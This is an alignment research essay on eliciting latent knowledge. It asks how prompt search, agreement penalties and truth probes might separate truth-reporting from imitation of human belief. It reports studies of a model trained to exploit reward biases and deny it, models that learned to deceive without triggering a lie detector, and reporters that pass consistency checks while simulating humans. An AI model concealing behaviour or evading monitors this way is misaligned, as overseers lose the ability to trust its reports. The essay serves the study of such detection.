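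One prize-winning proposal in the contest used a series of such cases. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. At that point a human simulator's answer changes abruptly, though the event has barely changed. The Center objected that a small change in a predictor's state can represent a large change in the world, so a penalty on abrupt changes may also penalize the translator. Similarly, changing a single character in program code can introduce or remove a fault.

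More generally, a bad reporter could give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is usually possible, and that it might take less computation than translation if the predictor is complicated enough. But they are unsure, and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage. A written prompt seems less likely than a trained reporter to pass such checks by accident, because the search has less room to build an elaborate strategy. But if the user scores thousands of prompts on the same pairs, the search may find one that works only on those pairs.

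### Penalising agreement with human belief

A more direct approach is to write an explicit human-belief prompt p_H, such as "Answer as an ordinary reviewer would", and penalise agreement with it on unlabelled hard questions. For a prompt p, the penalty R(p) is the share of those questions on which the model gives the same answer under p as under p_H.

Take the running example with correct easy labels and 40% of the hard questions misleading, and suppose that the truth-reporting prompt and p_H each miss 5% of the time, independently. On ordinary questions, the two prompts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. On misleading questions, they agree only if exactly one of them misses, which has a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Their overall agreement is

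0.60 × 0.905 + 0.40 × 0.095 ≈ 0.58

while p_H agrees with itself every time. So far the penalty works as intended, but other prompts can do better. The table assumes that every prompt matches 95% of the easy labels and that λ is 0.10.

| Prompt | Agreement with p_H on hard questions | Score after penalty | True answers on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_H itself | 1.00 | 0.85 | 59% |
| Another human-belief prompt, with independent misses | 0.91 | 0.86 | 59% |
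| Truth-reporting | 0.58 | 0.89 | 95% |
| Random answers to hard questions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Reverses p_H's answer to every hard question | 0 | 0.95 | 41% |

The highest-scoring prompt is the least accurate. A reader would probably reject "If a reviewer would struggle with this code, answer the opposite of what they would conclude". But "Reviewers are too trusting, so be suspicious of complicated code" sounds sensible and could change the model's answers in the same way.

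Setting a target for agreement instead of minimising it would rule out complete reversal. If the user somehow knew that 40% of the hard questions were misleading, the search could look for prompts with an agreement of 0.58. But a prompt that reverses p_H's answers on a random 42% of the hard questions would also meet the target while being right only about 51% of the time. The target doesn't require a prompt to disagree with people only on the questions that people get wrong.

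A random sample of hard questions with verified answers would supply some of this information. The sample would have to include questions that people get right. The reversing prompt gives true answers to 95% of the misleading questions but only 5% of the ordinary ones, so it would score almost perfectly on a test containing only people's known mistakes. With a good sample, though, the user could put the verified answers straight into J(p), and the penalty could then help only with kinds of mistakes that the sample doesn't cover.

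The penalty also relies on p_H producing human answers, which GPT-5.4 failed to give when it played a primary-school pupil. If "Answer as an ordinary reviewer would" draws out the model's own best answers instead, agreement is 0.91 for the truth-reporting prompt and 0.58 for the real human-belief prompt, so the penalty favours human belief. The user can avoid this by asking people for their opinions on the hard questions. Those opinions needn't be correct, since the search would use them only as a record of what people believe.

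### A disguised human simulator

The reversing prompt's answers still depend entirely on human belief, since anyone who knows the rule can reverse them again to recover p_H's answers. A better penalty might measure how much the answers, or the activations behind them, reveal about what people believe. In the running example, someone who saw only the reversed answers could work out people's beliefs on hard questions 95% of the time, compared with about 59% for someone who saw only the truth-reporting prompt's answers.

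Several contest proposals used this idea. One was to train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and to penalise the reporter if the second model succeeded. The Alignment Research Center replied that a human simulator can be disguised by scrambling its calculation so thoroughly that nobody can adapt it to any other task, even though it still gives the person's answer. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, even the disguised version may be simpler than translating.

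A short written prompt probably can't make a frozen model scramble its calculations in this way, though a long soft prompt might. A more immediate problem is that the model may represent a reviewer's likely opinion under every prompt, including the truth-reporting one, because it has read a lot about reviewers. A penalty for finding that opinion in the activations would then affect both the truth-reporting prompt and the human-belief prompt.

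### Scoring prompts with a truth probe

Activations could instead help to identify the truth. If a user has a probe for truth, like the ones in contrast-consistent search, the search could reward a prompt for agreeing with the probe on hard questions. Search methods can already use scores based on activations. For example, *ContextBench* (2025) benchmarks methods that search for fluent text to activate chosen features inside a model.

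The probe doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right about a share a of the hard questions and its errors are independent of the prompts' errors, the truth-reporting prompt's lead in agreement is

0.36(2a − 1)

where 0.36 is the difference in accuracy between the two prompts. A probe that is right 90% of the time gives a lead of about 29 points, and one that is right 60% of the time gives about 7. But if the probe matches people's beliefs 90% of the time instead of the truth, the human-belief prompt leads by the same 29 points. The method therefore needs some reason to think that the probe itself doesn't track human belief.

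Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, so that a model answered correctly when the prompt included the name "Alice" and made systematic mistakes when it included "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, with Bob's name in the prompt, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's.

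The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The baseline was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. The models therefore still represented the right answers when they gave wrong ones.

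This resembles the choice between prompts, because one word in the text determined which kind of answer the model gave. But the planted errors followed simple rules, and the same fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. Errors that come from a reviewer's oversight might show up differently inside a model.

Mallen and colleagues also noted that in Alice's prompts, the correct answer is the same as the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore recommended using the earliest layer that gave nearly the best results on the training questions.

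They also tried to detect untruthful answers without deciding what the right answers were. They recorded the usual pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose readings departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The method might not expose a human-belief prompt, because such a prompt makes the model imitate the reviewer on easy questions as well as hard ones, and the pattern may not change between them.

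### Does the probe measure truth?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) shows how badly the ambiguity can mislead. It used a game in which a model learns a secret number, either 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true number from the answer the game requires, because the two are always the same there. One version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. On its conversations with the rival, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked the true numbers almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

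The mixed training data in effect included cases where human belief and the truth differ, labeled with the truth. If a probe is trained only on questions that people answer correctly, belief and truth fit the labels equally well, just as they do when a prompt is chosen on those questions. The probe may still find the truth if the model represents truth more simply than belief.

The mixed training also used about twice as many examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The game's prompt also stated the secret number, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of it, and there is no such copy when a model has to infer a fault in code.

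In the same study, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 system prompts and trained a new ally-only probe for each. On conversations with rivals, the AUROC of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another system prompt and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. If a prompt search trained a new probe for each candidate, a prompt might therefore score well because it changed what the probe measures. Training one probe and keeping it fixed seems safer.

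A fixed probe still has to work on hard questions, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. In those models, probes carried over well to new kinds of questions. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes carried over much less well when a task required a few extra steps of computation (the hotel code requires several), and that the results depended on the layer and the instructions.

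A probe can also become less accurate on data that differs from its training data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), moving a probe to another medical specialty lowered its AUROC by only about 0.03, and changing the style of language lowered it by about 0.10. Moving it to another dataset had much less predictable effects. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier truth probes failed on simple negations, which suggested that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Human belief correlates with truth in most collections of facts, since most of what people write down as fact is true.

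Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Split Personality Training*. They trained a small set of extra weights that they switch on after the model has answered, so that an "honest persona" can review the answer. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The model never admitted this when asked, but the added persona identified 96.6% of the affected answers and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same text caught only 46.1% of the affected answers.

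None of the persona's training examples contained the invented biases, but its reviews often described them. It therefore reported information that its training labels didn't contain, which a solution to ELK must also do. But the task was to expose concealed behaviour, not to correct a mistake that people share. Dietz and colleagues also warn that if the training examples accuse the model of mistakes it didn't make, the persona will learn spurious correlations instead of honest reporting. A prompt search could use such a persona to judge hard answers, provided the persona's training hadn't taught it to give the verdict a person would expect.

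### Searching against the probe

Even a good probe becomes less reliable when a search tries to maximise its score. Suppose the probe scores each candidate prompt from the activations that the prompt produces, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Among 1,000 equally good prompts, the largest overestimate will be about 10 points. That is less than the 29-point lead from a probe that is right 90% of the time, but more than the 7-point lead from one that is right 60% of the time.

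The errors may also be larger on prompts found by a search. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could distinguish machine-optimised prompts from ordinary text by their activations. Those prompts consisted largely of rare word fragments, so the errors may be smaller on readable ones. A probe trained on ordinary text would still be applied to unfamiliar activations, and the search might favour prompts that the probe happens to get wrong.

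Users can limit this by reading the probe under one fixed, neutral prompt, so that the candidates can't change its verdicts. The search could then gain only by matching those verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the truth-reporting prompt agrees with it 86% of the time. A prompt that reproduced every verdict would agree 100% of the time, although only 90% of its answers would be true. This is the same advantage the human simulator has, except that the prompt matches a probe instead of a person. It matters most if the probe's errors follow a simple pattern that a prompt can induce, such as misjudging negations.

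In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) show that optimising against probes can still be useful. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct doubtful claims, with rewards from probes that read the activations of the original, frozen model. The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest came from using the probes to flag doubtful claims as the model wrote and having it revise them, so the system still needed the probes after training.

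These probes were trained to match the verdicts of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They may have learned to predict those verdicts rather than the truth, and the experiment wasn't designed to tell the two apart. The difference hardly matters for claims that a web search can settle, but if no available grader would find a fault, a probe trained this way could miss it too.

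Training can also teach a model to evade a probe. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used an activation-based lie detector to help label training data. Some of the resulting models were honest, but others learned to deceive without setting off the detector. A more accurate detector, less exploration of new responses and a stronger penalty for departing from the original model all made honesty more likely. The corresponding precautions in a prompt search would be to use a better probe, try fewer candidates and stay close to a trusted starting prompt. The user could also keep a second probe out of the search and use it only to test the winning prompt, though two probes trained on the same labels may share the same errors.

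### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves the two theorems discussed earlier. Its result for perfect labels covers training strategies that are indifferent between all agents that perform equally well in training. A strategy that also uses activations need not be indifferent, because two agents can give the same answers but compute them differently. Similarly, a probe might show whether a prompt makes the model use its own view of the code or the reviewer's, even if prompts of both kinds lead to the same answer on every labelled question.

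However, a method can easily escape the theorem's condition without favouring the truthful prompt. A rule that always chose the prompt with an even number of letters would do so, because it would distinguish between prompts with equal scores. The penalties on length and computation also escape the condition, but they can still favour human belief. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internals as future work and do not claim that it would succeed. For prompt search, such feedback would work only if the probe kept tracking the model's own view on hard questions where people are wrong, even after the search had tried many prompts against it.
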